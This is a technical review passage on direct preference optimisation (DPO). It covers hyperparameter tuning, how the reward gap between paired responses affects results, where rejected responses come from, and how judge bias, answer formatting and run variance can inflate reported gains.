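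For comparison, PLC-DPO's average win rate of 59% over DPO corresponds to about 63 Elo points. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and judges differ, but a poorly tuned baseline could easily produce a gain of that size.

The best overall setting on Olmo 3's data used β = 0.01 at every model size. That is a tenth of the common default and the lowest value in the grid, so a lower one might have done better. Many papers inherit their DPO settings from earlier work, which can hurt performance. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback, the best of nine shared settings on Olmo 3's data became the worst for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one.

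Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing a setting. On average, the setting with the lowest loss gave results about halfway between the best and the worst. This is partly because losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But even with β fixed, a lower loss went with better benchmark scores on some models and worse scores on others.

Short runs worked better, with the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlating with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. A developer can therefore start runs with many settings and stop all but the promising ones early. Mahadik and colleagues trained with each setting only once, so some differences between neighboring settings may be due to chance.

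Comparing two methods at the same settings can't show which is better when both are well tuned. In one test of HyPO, Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.01 for both DPO and HyPO, following an earlier model called Zephyr, and described the comparison as fair. The test does isolate the effect of HyPO's formula at that setting. But HyPO trains toward a larger margin on many pairs, so its best β may differ from DPO's.

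### Which pairs from the same model work best

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the settings. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with ArmoRM. They calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ for each prompt, then built 21 datasets, each pairing responses from two fixed points in the score distribution, and ran DPO on each dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, excluding the three datasets whose chosen responses scored below the mean.

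| Rejected response | Chosen: μ | Chosen: μ+σ | Chosen: μ+2σ | Chosen: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| μ−2σ | 38.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| μ−σ | 31.3% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| μ | | 36.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| μ+σ | | | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| μ+2σ | | | | 25.9% |

Pairs with small gaps did badly. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ+2σ gave only 25.9%, although both responses scored well above the model's average. A gap of 2σ was often enough. With the chosen response at μ+2σ, moving the rejected one down from μ to μ−2σ added less than half a point.

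The quality of the chosen response also mattered. Two of these datasets have the same reward gap of 2σ, but pairing μ+2σ with μ gave a win rate 9 points higher than pairing μ with μ−2σ. A loss that depends only on the reward gap would treat the two datasets alike.

Using the worst of 200 samples as the rejected response, instead of one at μ−2σ, lowered performance by 5 to 6 points when the chosen response was at μ+2σ or higher. Xiao, Ye and colleagues suspect overfitting, because these pairs had the lowest training loss. Alternatively, the worst sample may often be broken in a way the model rarely repeats, so learning to avoid it changes little.

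This makes the usual practice of sampling five responses and pairing the best with the worst look sensible. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about 1.2σ below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7σ below. Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples and the rejected response from only five.

### Why another study favors small gaps

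Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) seem to give the opposite advice in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, arguing that these are the hardest and most instructive. On four datasets, their selection consistently beat five other selection methods. It also beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, which covered both reward model training and DPO.

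The two studies measure different gaps. Xiao, Ye and colleagues use a reward model's scores and always label the higher-scoring response as chosen, so their gap can't be negative. Qi and colleagues take an existing preference dataset and compute each pair's implicit margin with a separate preference-trained model. They rank the pairs by signed margin, so −5 comes before 0. The pairs with the "smallest" gaps are therefore the ones whose labels conflict most with the separate model's margins.

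This strongly affects which pairs they select. If the separate model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the selected 10% will contain only pairs whose labels it disagrees with. Disagreement on that scale is common. In Cho and colleagues' sample of UltraFeedback, a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels.

Qi and colleagues may therefore be training mostly on the pairs that Dr. DPO and ROPO treat as possibly mislabeled. The selection could still work if most of those labels are correct and the separate model is wrong about them. Ranking pairs by the absolute margin would show whether near ties or contradicted labels produce the gain.

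Their theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. They point out that the DPO gradient has a larger weight when the implicit margin is small, but they compute the margin with the separate model. The model they then train starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so every pair starts with the same weight of one half. They also argue that pairs with predicted preferences near 50% contain the most information. But judges may be evenly split on such a pair, in which case one more label would teach the model almost nothing.

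The evidence from Xiao, Ye and colleagues is more relevant to near ties, though σ doesn't measure preference strength. In their two example prompts, one standard deviation on ArmoRM's scale was 0.004 for one and 0.010 for the other. A gap of 1σ may be a near tie for one prompt and a clear win for another.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also supports selecting pairs with a reward model. UltraMix, its curated mixture of public datasets, outperformed larger individual datasets under the same DPO training procedure. The selection used both data quality and preference consistency, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing unreliable labels.

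### Where the two responses come from

A reliable label doesn't guarantee a useful preference pair. In the coding experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, every chosen response was a verified solution and every rejected one failed at least one test, so the labels were reliable. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions, then ran DPO with fixed settings, varying only the source of the rejected responses.

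Rejected responses from smaller models worked better than the student model's own failures at every size. For a 14-billion-parameter student, replacing failures from the student's original version with failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy on held-out problems from 59.7% to 63.3%. Using smaller models also cut the estimated computation for generating rejected responses by a factor of 2 to 108.

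Several controls help explain this. Using random text as the rejected response helped little more than further imitation of the chosen solutions. Real failures paired with the wrong prompts still beat random text at every size, so some of the benefit comes from general features of bad code. Among failures from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using those to which the reference model assigned low probability gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for those with high probability.

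According to the paper, this happens because a student's own failed program is often so close in wording to the correct solution that DPO has little to contrast. The preference itself isn't a near tie, since one program works and the other doesn't.

Preference pairs can help even when the student model could write something better than both responses. Geng and colleagues (2025) called this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites their work as evidence that pairs from weaker models can still improve a stronger one.

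DPO may improve a student using a pair of answers that are both worse than its own, because the loss depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards. Suppose the chosen answer contains one factual error and the rejected answer contains three, while the student would normally make none. Imitating the chosen answer would teach the student to make an error, whereas DPO teaches it to prefer fewer errors, and that preference may carry over to answers better than either one.

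Xiao, Ye and colleagues' experiments fit this idea. One of their datasets paired responses at μ−σ with responses at μ−2σ, both below the model's own average. Training on it still gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 29.6%, compared with the 22.9% that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured for the same model before training in their own tests. Raising the quality of the chosen responses gave much larger gains, however, and Pan and colleagues reported in 2026 that this quality often matters more than the contrast with the rejected response.

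Delta learning is a problem for remedies that directly raise the chosen response's probability. Cal-DPO's positive target and an added likelihood term both make sense only if the chosen response is worth imitating. If a model weaker than the student wrote that response, these remedies could pull the student towards the weaker model's level.

The source of the label also matters. In Hiss and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where both solutions in every pair were correct, a stronger judge helped DPO far more than the small model's own judgments did. Random rankings left accuracy almost unchanged. Ranking solutions by how confident the small model was in each word added 3.3 points without any judge. A developer whose pairs are all close in quality may therefore gain more from a better judge than from a loss designed for weak labels. The experiment covered only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters,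 so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Other reasons a method can score higher

Even a well-tuned comparison can mislead if the judge is related to the source of the training scores, as it is in DRDO's test on UltraFeedback and the AlpacaEval 2 results for reward-augmented DPO.

Using a second judge is a simple check, though agreement between two judges doesn't rule out a bias they share. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same responses. For trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, the two judges' rankings of DPO settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses differed too little.

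A preference for longer answers is probably one shared bias. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score corrects for it statistically, but the raw score can rise because a method produces longer answers. This may have happened when the SPPO model was trained on reward-augmented data.

Benchmarks with a single correct answer have a similar problem with formatting. Li reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scores 85.8% on GSM8K with SimPO and 76.4% with supervised fine-tuning when answers have to follow a strict format. A more flexible method of extracting the answers lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9, which shrinks the gap from 9.4 points to 0.6. Most of SimPO's apparent advantage in mathematics therefore came from how the model formatted its answers.

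Many papers also report a single training run for each method. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across five runs. If another method varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, larger than many reported gains. At 3 billion parameters, two runs of DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

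Most tests of the remedies used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and results may not carry over from one size to another even within that range. Mahadik and colleagues found that the rankings of DPO settings on their two smallest models correlated negatively with those on the three larger ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where pairwise losses matched or beat pointwise ones. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* included experiments with 72-billion-parameter models, but these varied the data and kept the loss the same.

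### What released models use

Developers can avoid near ties when they build the data by taking the chosen responses from a much larger model than the rejected ones, as in Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. The difference in ability should give most pairs a clear winner, so nobody has to judge each one. This is close to delta learning, although the stronger model in these pairs isn't necessarily weaker than the student.

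The ease of use that Lambert cites explains why developers choose DPO over reinforcement learning, but it isn't evidence that they tried the remedies for weak pairs and found them unhelpful.

Developers also tune DPO for each release. Mahadik and colleagues cite the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 reports and a training guide from the SmolLM developers as examples of recipes whose settings performed well for a particular model and dataset, often on a fixed set of capability benchmarks. Results from Mahadik and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks are unreliable for choosing settings. Across model sizes, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks' rankings of DPO settings ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate according to capability benchmarks was five times as high as the best according to chat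 benchmarks.

In 2024, before these comparisons, NVIDIA did change the loss for Nemotron-4 340B, adopting RPO out of concern that DPO unlearns good rejected responses. Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Li tested RPO, so it is still unclear whether RPO beats DPO when both get the same hyperparameter search.
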